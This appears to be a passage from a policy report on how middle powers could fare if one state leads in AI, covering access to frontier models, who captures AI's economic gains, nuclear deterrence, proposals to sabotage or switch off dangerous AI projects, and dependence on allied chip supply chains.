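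European law has a similar weakness. Since 2 August the EU has been able to enforce rules that let it examine the most powerful general-purpose models, and the Commission had said it would use them to get access to Mythos if necessary. ENISA received the model about five weeks later, though the Commission has not said whether the threat influenced this. If the US government forbade something the EU required, an American company would have to break one law or the other. In June Anthropic complied with the American order the same day, although it disagreed with it.

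Open-weight models are the only substitute that the US government cannot cut off, and they would have replaced much of what users lost in June. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, but it does not expect them to match Mythos 5 soon. A model that matches it later would be a poor substitute in cybersecurity, because defenders need to find flaws before attackers have an equally good model.

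Selective access is therefore already common for models with dangerous cyber abilities, while the loss of access to an ordinary commercial model has so far been brief. Rationing would most likely spread to ordinary models through a severe compute shortage, which would give companies and the US government a reason to put foreign customers last even when a model posed no security risk.

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that it would cost US allies about $500 billion over four years to escape dependence on foreign AI by building their own frontier model. Leicht would rather see them build leverage, for example by trading data centres for guaranteed access. The EU, Canada and Australia would start the project, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. Compute would take $275–300 billion, enough for about 3 million of the latest AI chips and the data centres to run them. Buying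 about half of the existing AI companies in these countries would cost roughly another $25 billion. Leicht says his figures could be well off but should be the right order of magnitude. Governments would have to provide most of the money at first, and the United States could try to stop the project by pressuring its members one at a time. The allies would also need US permission to begin, because the chips he has in mind come from Nvidia, an American company.

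## How the leading state could capture the economic gains from AI

Even a country with secure access to the best American models could do badly out of AI, because access does not determine who keeps the money AI makes. Discussions of this problem often mix up three claims: that AI companies abroad will take most of the profits, that the leading state's economy will outgrow all the others until they hardly matter, and that middle powers will become poorer than they are today.

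Any of these could happen without the other two. Suppose AI adds 10 to an economy of 100 and foreign AI companies charge 7 for it. The companies have taken most of the gain, but the country is still 3% richer, and if the leading state also grows by 3%, their relative sizes stay the same. Or suppose the leader grows much faster by using AI and robots at home, but sells nothing abroad. Other countries could keep growing at 2% a year, doubling their incomes in 35 years, and still end up with a tiny share of world output. A country whose economy depends on call centres and translation could become poorer because its customers switch to a free open-weight model, even if no AI company profits from the switch and the leading state grows no faster than anyone else.

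### Could one economy outgrow all the others?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. He describes the essay as speculative and tentative, and he does not consider how other states' armed forces might respond.

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the larger stays the same multiple of the smaller. Davidson thinks AGI combined with capable robots could make growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. A country today cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers, but with AGI it could spend that output on chips and robots, which would do more work and produce still more output to spend.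 Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

A simple equation for this kind of growth is dY/dt = aY², where Y is output and a is a constant. The growth rate is aY, so a bigger economy grows faster. An economy that starts at Y₀ reaches Y₀/(1 − aY₀t) after t years. If a = 0.001, two economies with outputs of 30 and 20 that neither trade nor share technology start out growing at 3% and 2% a year.

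| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 6 |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 51 |

If both economies grew exponentially at the same rate, the larger would stay 1.5 times the size of the smaller. Under this formula, the smaller economy falls from 40% of combined output to 2%, even though it almost triples in size. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output soon after year 33, which is impossible, so it can only describe a period before energy, land or raw materials run short.

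Trade changes the result because, if growth depends on the size of a whole trading bloc, the United States, with about 25% of world output, would grow more slowly than the rest of the world if the other countries traded with one another. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. This estimate works if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

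Giving up trade would slow growth, even for the leader. If the two economies in the example traded freely and both grew at a rate set by their combined size, they would reach 300 and 200 after 18 years. Without trade, they would reach only 65 and 31. The actual loss could be larger, because no country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, for example, American companies would have to rediscover much of what it knows about printing chips. This gives such suppliers leverage for as long as they are needed. Davidson replies that a leader with more than half of world output would still be ahead if a sudden break cut everyone's output to a third. If output were doubling every year, the leader would soon recover the loss. It could also decouple gradually, or threaten a break to negotiate trade terms that kept it ahead.

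He is least sure about copying. Followers can adopt technology without inventing it, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for decades. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* notes that countries' incomes have been converging since 2000. AI has also spread through copying. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on American training techniques, and OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph of how its performance improved with more computing.

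To prevent copying, the US government would have to block sales that American companies badly want to make, and accept a smaller economy in return for a larger share of world output. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this to other democracies. He can more easily imagine it if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy. He also thinks the United States and its allies might together outgrow authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls on chips. Allied middle powers would then benefit, at least at first.

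A bloc that captures the gains from AI might later split. Among 100 people with equal wealth, 51 could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Fear of being left out of the second bloc might stop people from forming the first. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome this fear, and that a single country need not worry because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. A bloc of allied states is more vulnerable because it has no government above it.

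The essay's other argument concerns resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest could produce vastly more. If each country took a share of these resources in proportion to its economy, the leader's share of world output would not rise, but it could become permanent. Without new resources, the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. The leader's share would rise only if the first country to arrive could take nearly everything, and Davidson leaves open whether it could.

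Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It might have to grow its machines and buildings from $1 trillion to more than the $400 trillion that everyone else owns before a rival matched its AI. If it had nine months, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson expected capital to double in about a year just after AGI and thought the company would probably fail to do this, though he later added that he had underestimated its chances.

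Overall, he thinks a US-led bloc could well come to dominate world output if it stopped technology from spreading, but he is unsure whether it could. The argument is stronger as an account of what a determined leader could do than as a forecast, because American companies now compete for foreign customers. Ordinary commerce would carry the technology abroad unless a government stopped it.

### Who gets paid when AI does the work

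AI can supply designs, software and decisions, but much of their value depends on things AI cannot supply by itself. A better engine needs a factory, a data centre needs land and power, and a new drug needs patients for its clinical trials. Economists call such inputs complements, because each makes the other more valuable. When one input becomes plentiful, the owners of the still-scarce inputs can charge more, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States.

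Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching workers in a German factory to build better robots with the machines they already have. Suppose this advice is worth €100 million a year to the factory and costs €10 million to provide. An AI company without rivals could charge nearly €100 million. Several companies with equally good models would undercut one another until the price was close to €10 million, leaving the factory about €90 million. If other factories got the same advice, competition between them would pass much of the gain to customers through lower prices.

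In a later post for Forethought, Davidson adds that companies that produce general-purpose technologies often capture only a small fraction of the value. If this is also true of AI, middle powers with access to the best models might stay economically important indefinitely.

This hope depends on continued competition. One AI company could pull ahead of the others, or the leading state could keep the best systems off the market. A large frontier premium would then let the seller take much more of the gain. Complements may also become less scarce. Robots could build new factories, and AI could learn much of what experienced engineers know, though land and mineral deposits would be harder to replace. American AI companies could also use their profits to buy the complements, as one does with European carmakers in *Europe 2031*. Profits from factories in Europe would then go to American owners.

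### Output, income and tax revenue

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures production inside a country's borders, while gross national income measures what its residents earn. Suppose a German factory has sales of 100 and buys only AI from outside, paying a Californian company 20. That purchase is an import, so the factory adds 80 to German GDP. It pays 50 in wages and makes a profit of 30. If an American company owns the factory, the profit still counts towards German GDP, but German residents earn only 50. Ireland's GDP, for example, is far above its residents' income because foreign multinationals book large profits there.

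Companies can also choose where they report their profits. An AI company might transfer its software rights to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. The subsidiary could then charge the company's German branch a licence fee large enough to eliminate the branch's taxable profit. RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* recommends that the United States stop companies from avoiding tax by moving intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries.

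The larger risk to public finances is that governments will have less wage income to tax. According to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, labour receives 50–70% of national income worldwide, and taxes on it provide nearly half of government revenue in developed countries. Most rich countries tax profits more lightly than wages. Windfall Trust's *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* adds that if the profits go to companies based abroad, a government may lose the right to tax them at all.

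An employee who costs a company €60,000 a year might bring the state €24,000 in income tax and social contributions. If the company replaces her with an American AI service that costs €20,000 a year, its profit rises by €40,000, and the state collects €10,000 of that through a 25% tax on profits. The state loses €14,000 a year, before paying any unemployment benefit. If the AI company charged €55,000 instead, the employer's profit would rise by only €5,000 and the state would collect €1,250.

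ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues that fears about the tax base are exaggerated (ITIF 2026). It calculates that labour's share of US income would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in a single year to push tax revenue below the previous year's level, and that economic growth would make up the loss a year later. Over the past 73 years the share has fallen by about 0.1% annually. But the calculation is for the United States, which can tax the AI companies' profits.

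The Financial Times' *Generating tax revenues in an automated world* describes a simulation in which 12% of workers are displaced, including translators and junior software developers. It found less disruption than the researchers expected. The simulation has a similar limitation because it assumes that domestic companies and consumers keep most of the gains, which may not hold for a middle power that imports its AI.

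Competition among AI companies would not fully solve the revenue problem. As RAND points out, very cheap AI could let new businesses undercut existing ones until profit margins and the taxes on profits almost disappeared. Consumers would benefit, but the treasury would lose money. A consumption tax would recover some of that money, and it would apply where the customer lives, wherever the AI company books its profits.

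Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, also expect governments to rely less on taxing labour. They want taxes on AI to distinguish services sold to final users from investment that makes the economy more productive. But Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that governments are struggling to define what to tax, whether robots or the tokens (small pieces of text) that models process. Without a workable tax, a middle power would have to hope that the leading state shared its profits voluntarily.

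### How a country could become poorer

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) shows how a country could lose by buying a useful new technology, even though it could always decline to buy. In the paper's main model, a foreign monopolist sells AI to local companies, charging each a fee for access and another for use. Companies that adopt it no longer need less-skilled workers, who crowd into other jobs and push down wages there.

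Each company adopts AI because it saves money, and has no reason to care that its fees leave the country or that the workers it dismisses push down wages elsewhere. The monopolist typically charges the highest fees at which companies will still adopt AI, so it takes most of the savings and leaves the country with lower wages and little to make up for them.

Athey and Scott Morton express the change in a country's real income as the product of three terms:

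(m₀/m₁)<sup>α</sup> × (F/(F + φ))<sup>α/(σ−1)</sup> × (Y₁/Y₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the costs of producing one unit before and after AI, and α is the share of household spending that goes to the industry using AI. F is each company's domestic licence fee, φ is the AI supplier's access fee, and σ measures how readily customers switch between products. Y₀ and Y₁ are national income before and after AI. The middle term reflects the loss of variety when high fees keep companies out of the market.

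Suppose α is 0.5 and σ is 5. Suppose also that AI cuts production costs by 20%, the access fee is a quarter of the licence fee and national income falls by 10%. The three terms are then about 1.12, 0.97 and 0.90, which multiply to 0.98, so the country is about 2% poorer despite its lower production costs.

The model is theoretical and does not estimate how likely this is. Its bad outcome requires a supplier with considerable market power and displaced workers who cannot find productive work. Competition would help. Price regulation would also help if it covered both fees, because a supplier facing a cap on one would raise the other. Athey and Scott Morton also warn that a country may lose skills and businesses that are hard to rebuild. The country would then find it harder to refuse the next price increase.

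### What current estimates say

Economists who model AI's economic effects across many countries have so far found modest gaps between them. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund study, estimates how much AI would raise GDP over ten years.

| Region | High productivity growth | Low productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
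| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia and elsewhere | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

On the higher figures, the American economy would grow by only about 1% relative to Europe's over the decade. Poorer countries gain least because fewer of their jobs suit AI and they are less prepared to use it. Cerutti and colleagues also model restrictions that halve the productivity gains of low-income countries and of every emerging economy except China. The American gain is then more than three times that of low-income countries. America's rich allies keep full access in this scenario, so it does not show what a suspension longer than the one in June would cost them.

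*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) calculates each industry's productivity gain by multiplying the time AI saves on suitable tasks, the share of tasks that are suitable and the increase in the share of companies using AI. If AI improves performance by 30%, half the tasks are suitable and the share of companies using AI rises by 40 percentage points, productivity rises by 6%. In the paper's central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person. Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom of that range, while the United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are near the top. Over ten years, real income per person in a country at the top would rise by about 9% relative to a country at the bottom.

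Their study also tests whether a country could leave AI adoption to others. It would pay less for imports, but its own exports would face cheaper competition. For the median country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, these effects almost cancel out, leaving a gain of 0.03 points a year. The UK would lose about 0.2 points a year in competitiveness because it exports so many financial services. By contrast, if every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, productivity growth in the countries that gain least would rise by about 0.7 points a year instead of 0.1. This supports the advice in *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) that middle powers should compete to make the best use of AI, as long as they can buy it at a competitive price.

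These numbers don't refute Davidson, because the studies address a different question. Filippucci and colleagues do not model the companies that produce AI, and they assume that competition passes the gains on to users, so their results can't show who would capture the profits if competition were weak. Their slow scenario is also based on what language models could do in 2023, and today's models can do far more.

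The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) examines whether AI could make countries diverge economically, as the industrial revolution did. The estimates it collects of AI's effect on the level of GDP range from about 1% to 45%. It also cites an older model that implies growth of 45% a year if AI could do every human task, but it largely leaves AGI out of its analysis. Economists' projections differ from Davidson's mostly because economists assume that AI remains a tool for human workers, while Davidson assumes that it replaces them.

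### Data that would show who is gaining

Fees and prices should provide the earliest evidence of whether the leading state is capturing the gains. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, value the working time that AI now saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. This figure gives a rough benchmark to compare with what customers pay, although time saved is not the same as income. If a country's payments to foreign AI companies stay small relative to the value of the time it saves, its users are keeping most of the value.

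| What to measure | Sign that the leading state is capturing the gains | Sign that the gains are spreading |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the best models and the cost of running them | Price stays far above cost | Competition pushes price towards cost |
| Middle powers' spending on foreign AI and the savings from it | Fees take most of the savings | Users keep most of the savings |
| GDP and national income in middle powers | GDP rises faster than income | The two rise together |
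| Ownership of new factories and robots | Companies from the leading state own most of them | Local owners keep a large share |
| Growth rates | The leader's growth keeps accelerating and others do not follow | Others speed up after a delay |
| Real wages and tax revenue in middle powers | They fall while output rises | They rise with output |

A country can become richer even as its share of world output shrinks. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the EU's share fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, partly because emerging economies grew quickly, but Europeans became much richer over those years. To tell whether its country is becoming poorer, a middle power's government would need to track both what residents can buy after inflation, taxes and payments abroad, and the public services that tax revenue funds.

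## Whether nuclear and other military deterrents would still protect middle powers

A country whose economy falls far behind the leading state's may still be too dangerous to attack. Deterrence means persuading another state not to act by convincing it that the action would bring it too much harm or be too unlikely to work. Nuclear weapons allow a weak state to deter a strong one because the weak state can destroy the strong one's cities without first defeating its army. To gain a decisive military advantage over a nuclear-armed middle power such as Britain, France or India, the leading state would need a way to escape retaliation.

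The protection nuclear weapons provide depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with them after a nuclear attack. Weapons that an enemy could destroy in a surprise attack add little protection and may tempt it to strike first in a crisis. A small arsenal can be enough if part of it is very hard to find.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win with a much smaller army and economy, and a government usually cares more about its own survival than an invader does about removing it.

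### What Britain and France have

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that France has about 290 warheads, compared with roughly 4,400 in Russia's military stockpile. Britain has about 225, according to the Arms Control Association's *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*. In 2021 the British government raised its warhead limit from 225 to 260 and stopped publishing the actual number.

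Britain and France each have four missile submarines and keep at least one at sea at all times. Britain has no other way to deliver nuclear weapons. France also has air-launched cruise missiles, but according to iNFOnews, more than 80% of its warheads are for submarines. *To be free one must be feared* (2026), from the Russian think tank PIR Center, puts the number of French submarine warheads at about 250, a quarter of what the four boats could carry. If France divided them equally, each boat would have about 60, roughly as many as North Korea's whole arsenal.

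France builds its own missiles, while Britain depends on the United States for its Trident missiles and is developing its next warhead in parallel with an American one. A British prime minister can order a launch without American permission, but Britain could not keep the missiles working indefinitely without American help. If the United States became the leading state, it could weaken the British deterrent by ending this help, without having to find Britain's submarines. Kristensen and Korda note that President Trump's unpredictability raised significant concerns about the partnership in 2025. That year, Britain announced that it would buy 12 American F-35A aircraft to join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement. From the early 2030s, the aircraft will give Britain a second way to deliver nuclear weapons, but the bombs will be American and Britain will need American consent to use them.

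France has moved towards protecting its neighbours as well as itself. In March 2026 President Macron announced a doctrine of "forward deterrence". Under it, according to the Atlantic Council's *What Macron's changes to French nuclear policy mean for European security* (2026), France will build more warheads, stop disclosing how many it has, allow nuclear weapons to be based outside its territory and cooperate more closely with European partners. Extra warheads would be of little use against an enemy that could find the submarines carrying them. Moving aircraft among allied bases may help more, because an attacker would have more places to watch.

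### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours about their *Foreign Affairs* article on AI and nuclear deterrence, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani described three ways to defeat a second strike: destroying all of a country's nuclear weapons at once, disabling the systems that control them, and intercepting the missiles after launch. To destroy all of Britain's or France's weapons at once, an attacker would have to find their submarines at sea, which are harder to locate than ports and air bases because they move.

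AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects cheaper engineering to make much larger search systems affordable. Satellite radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and lasers can detect submarines within about 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would have to follow each submarine, because the satellites would detect it only briefly.

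The sceptics reply that the sea is vast and noisy, and radar barely penetrates it. Submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009. Defenders can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false targets. Winter-Levy cites research by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. During the Cold War, however, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for a time, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

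A small submarine fleet gives an attacker fewer boats to find. Suppose the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying any one submarine. If Britain has one boat at sea, the chance that it survives to retaliate is 5%. If the searches are independent, the chance that at least one boat survives would be almost 10% with two boats at sea and 40% with ten. The increase would be smaller if the same new sensor could find more than one boat.

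Even a 5% chance of losing dozens of cities might deter most leaders from attacking a nuclear-armed state. They would also have to trust the estimate that the attack had a 95% chance of success, although nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's whole nuclear force. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success of an operation with thousands of untested steps.

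Mobile launchers, trucks that carry missiles, matter more to India and Pakistan than to Britain and France, which have none. AI could search satellite images for these launchers much faster than human analysts. But the defender can hide them under netting, move them at night or under cloud, and build decoys. These measures are cheap and don't require AI as good as the attacker's.

### Missile defence and command systems

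If a first strike had already destroyed most of an arsenal, missile defence would only need to stop what was left, but it would still have to be extremely reliable. If one French submarine survived and launched 60 warheads, a defence with a 99% chance of stopping each one would have only a 55% chance of stopping them all, assuming interceptions succeed or fail independently. The retaliating state can also add decoys, which cost much less than interceptors, or avoid missile defences altogether, for example by using underwater drones against ports. Russia is already developing a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

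Pimpale argues that AI could overcome the cost problem of missile defence. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender loses a spending race. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, because so much of the work is design, testing and administration. In his example, however, the price of an interceptor falls to $100,000, a hundredfold cut, whereas a tenfold cut would only lower it to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

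Pimpale's evidence for even a tenfold cost cut is incomplete. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up between about half and 70% of spending. Eliminating all of it would reduce costs by a factor of two or three, so the rest of the cut would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing. He expects parts to become cheaper too, since their prices also include a lot of engineering work.

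The high cost of missile defence protects a small arsenal less than a large one, because a rich attacker can afford to outspend its opponent. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a defence that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. A tenth of that would be about half of what the largest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters this year. Britain and France therefore have more reason than Russia to worry about cheap interceptors.

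The remaining approach is to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems, and also the hardest to assess. Governments keep much of their command equipment off public networks and have several backups. An attacker could not test its malware on the real system without risking discovery, and the defender might mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. As a further safeguard, each of Britain's nuclear-armed submarines carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order retaliation, so cutting communications would not guarantee the attacker's safety.

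### How quickly the balance could change

Whether deterrents would still work depends on whether AI improves an attacker's abilities faster than other states can adapt. Other countries would see new satellites and interceptors long before the attacker had enough of them. Better analysis of data the attacker already collects would be much harder to notice, so the attacker might become able to find British or French submarines without either country knowing. Adaptation can also be slow. France's plan to add two squadrons of nuclear-capable aircraft, for example, runs until 2035.

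The attacker would probably need a large lead in AI, not just an early one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest in *Against racing to AGI* that a one-generation lead may not bring dominance, while a 15-generation lead might. A middle power with fairly good AI could use it to improve its decoys and protect its networks. The sceptics therefore have the better argument while progress is gradual and access to AI is wide, but their case is weaker if one country makes years of progress in months and keeps the results to itself.

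A deterrent can also lose some of its value while it still works. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe a technology can do, even if they are wrong. If the British government came to doubt that its submarines could hide, it might make concessions in a crisis, or let commanders launch with less authorisation from London. The second choice would make retaliation more certain but raise the risk of accidental war.

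### What nuclear weapons cannot prevent

North Korea shows how much protection a small arsenal can give. It has about 60 warheads. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic output, yet neither can safely invade it, and years of sanctions have not made it give up its weapons. Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons existed, a country like this would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it.

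North Korea also shows the limits of that protection. It remains poor, largely isolated and dependent on trade with China, and its weapons have not forced other countries to lift sanctions or sell it advanced technology. For a middle power that depends on foreign AI, a similar arsenal could preserve its territory and government while its companies lost access to the models and chips they needed. British and French warheads made no difference to the suspension of access in June 2026.

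Fearon's auction helps explain why. A nuclear threat is believable only if the issue matters enough to justify risking national destruction, and few economic disputes do. The table applies this reasoning to actions a leading state might take against a nuclear-armed middle power.

| Action by the leading state | Would a nuclear threat be believable? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion or removal of the government by force | Yes | The country's survival is at stake |
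| Seizure of a small or distant territory | Uncertain | The attacker may care as much as the defender |
| Suspension of access to AI models or chips | No | Retaliation would cost far more than the lost access |
| Purchase of important companies | No | The owners sell voluntarily, and no single sale is decisive |
| Repeated cyberattacks and covert influence | Rarely | The source may be unclear, and the harm builds up gradually |

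Gradual pressure is especially hard to deter. A government might fight rather than lose control of its economy and foreign policy all at once, but accept 20 smaller concessions over ten years because no single one is worth a war.

### Threatening to disable the leader's AI

Another way to prevent domination would be to stop the leading state from building such powerful AI. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that if one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. The attacks might start with hacking and, if necessary, move on to missile strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter states from racing ahead. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which each side refrains from a nuclear attack because the other could retaliate.

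In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the argument into three steps, using China as the threatened state and the United States as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a superintelligent America to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks. He then gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is about 25%.

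The last two steps would be harder for a middle power. Britain and France might learn a lot about American projects from their citizens working in the leading labs, and both could attempt cyberattacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think developers cannot currently prevent sabotage by a capable state. But disabling one data centre would barely delay a country with most of the world's AI compute. A longer delay would require repeated attacks, and the United States could respond by ending trade, intelligence sharing or support for Britain's missiles.

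France would be less exposed because its nuclear forces are independent, but it would still have to persuade Washington that it would risk a nuclear war over a computing project. The danger from such a project would grow gradually, with no obvious moment to act. Suppose, for illustration, that France had a 20% chance of acting and the United States a 30% chance of backing down. With Delaney's first figure unchanged, the overall chance would fall from 25% to about 4%. Even a successful attack might only give China the lead, unless France could stop the Chinese project too.

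### Giving many states the power to intervene

A 2026 proposal tries to solve this problem by giving many states the ability to intervene. An international body would move most frontier compute to a few remote sites, supervise AI development there and monitor its use. Member states would hold remote off-switches, and a minority of perhaps 30% could vote to shut down a dangerous project. If the body were captured or abused, states with suitable weapons could destroy the sites as a last resort.

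This would give middle powers much more influence than they would have alone. In a group of 30 countries, nine could stop a project without American or Chinese consent, and without hacking a superpower's data centres or defeating its air defences. But the low threshold could also let nine governments use the switch to extract trade concessions or shut down systems that hospitals relied on.

The larger difficulty is getting the leading state to join. It would have to give up exclusive control of its most valuable technology and make its data centres vulnerable. Under the proposal, Britain, France and other European countries would apply pressure by stating in advance what kinds of AI development might lead them to intervene. France might also add land-based missiles to strengthen its deterrent. But these threats would have to be credible before the international system existed, so they would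 face the same problems as a British or French version of MAIM.

The off-switches could fail if the host country secretly disabled them or moved chips elsewhere. They would be most useful in an agreement the leader already wanted, where treaty-based shutdown rights could make its promises easier to check. The proposal is much less convincing as a way to force an unwilling superpower to cooperate. Its author thinks the United States would need more than three to five years after reaching AGI to gain a decisive military advantage, which would leave time to negotiate. But he or she is unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

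### Allies without nuclear weapons

Germany, Japan, South Korea and Canada rely on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Taiwan has no formal defence treaty with the United States. If the United States did not defend them, an attacker could conquer any of these countries with conventional forces. Fearon expects AI to improve targeting and other battlefield abilities, which could help an attacker take territory from a state without nuclear weapons. Such a state could hide and disperse its missiles, but it could not threaten to destroy the attacker's cities.

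An American lead in AI might strengthen the US guarantee to defend its allies against other countries. If the United States could destroy more of an enemy's missiles before launch and intercept some of the rest, it would face less damage in a war over Japan or Germany, so its promise to fight would be easier to believe. A Chinese lead could weaken the guarantee by making American retaliation less certain.

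An American guarantee cannot protect an ally from the United States. A president who wanted better trade terms or control of a supplier could threaten to withdraw protection, and an ally with no alternative would find it hard to refuse. Doubts about the guarantee already exist. According to the Arms Control Association, President Trump said in January 2026 that he was not sure NATO would help the United States if it were attacked.

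France offers a partial alternative in Europe. Macron named Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark as key partners, and said French nuclear-armed aircraft might deploy temporarily to allied countries. The French president would still decide whether to use the weapons, so these countries would replace some of their dependence on the United States with dependence on France. Japan and South Korea have no similar offer.

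Middle powers could build their own nuclear weapons, and Fearon thinks AI might make this easier. But they would risk sanctions and the loss of American protection before they had an arsenal that could survive a first strike and retaliate. Waiting until another state had a decisive AI advantage could be even riskier, because that state might detect the programme early and be able to stop it.

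## What the leading state needs from its allies, before and after a decisive lead

The United States leads in AI partly because its allies supply things it can't quickly make or find elsewhere. American companies design most of the best AI chips, but a Taiwanese company makes them with Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, and most of their memory comes from South Korea. Allies also buy American AI, host American forces and vote with Washington in international bodies. In a dispute over access to AI models, few people would believe an ally's nuclear threat, but they might believe a threat to delay chip deliveries. How much that threat matters to the United States depends on how long it would have to go without the chips.

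### Chips and the machines that make them

ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The machines took about two decades to develop and rely on mirrors from Zeiss, a German company with no real competitor. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export them, but the US government also has a say because ASML makes the light sources in San Diego. At today's pace of engineering, the United States would probably need ten years or more to build an equivalent. If ASML stopped deliveries, the machines already in use would keep running for a while, but they need its spare parts and technicians.

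Chip production is almost as concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) earned 75% of the world's revenue from making chips to other companies' designs, up from 72% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research. Samsung of South Korea earned 6% and SMIC of China 5%. These figures cover chips of every kind, and TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips is higher.

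TSMC's plants in Arizona give an idea of how long replacement takes. The company announced the first one in 2020. In July 2026, one plant was producing chips, the second was due to receive its equipment late in the year, and the third was due to receive its equipment in September 2027, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the target for mass-producing 3-nanometre chips at the second plant. TSMC has made that generation in Taiwan since late 2022 and has moved on to a newer one. It broke ground on a fifth Arizona plant on 4 December, but there is no public date for production.

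More money would not speed this up much. In July TSMC promised another $100 billion for at least four more plants, bringing its American commitment to $265 billion (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). At the December ceremony its chairman announced a further $100 billion, although *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that formal statements still list $265 billion. Most of these plants will not produce chips before 2028. Intel, an American company, also makes advanced chips in Arizona, but adapting a chip design to another manufacturer's process can take a year or more.

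AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data fast enough. SamMobile (2026) reports that the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung had 50% and 33% of that market in the second quarter. They are less dominant in ordinary working memory, with a combined 63%. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives Micron, an American company, 24% of that larger market. Micron also makes high-bandwidth memory, so the United States could replace Korean memory sooner than Taiwanese chips. China's CXMT increased its share of ordinary memory from 4% to 10% in a year.

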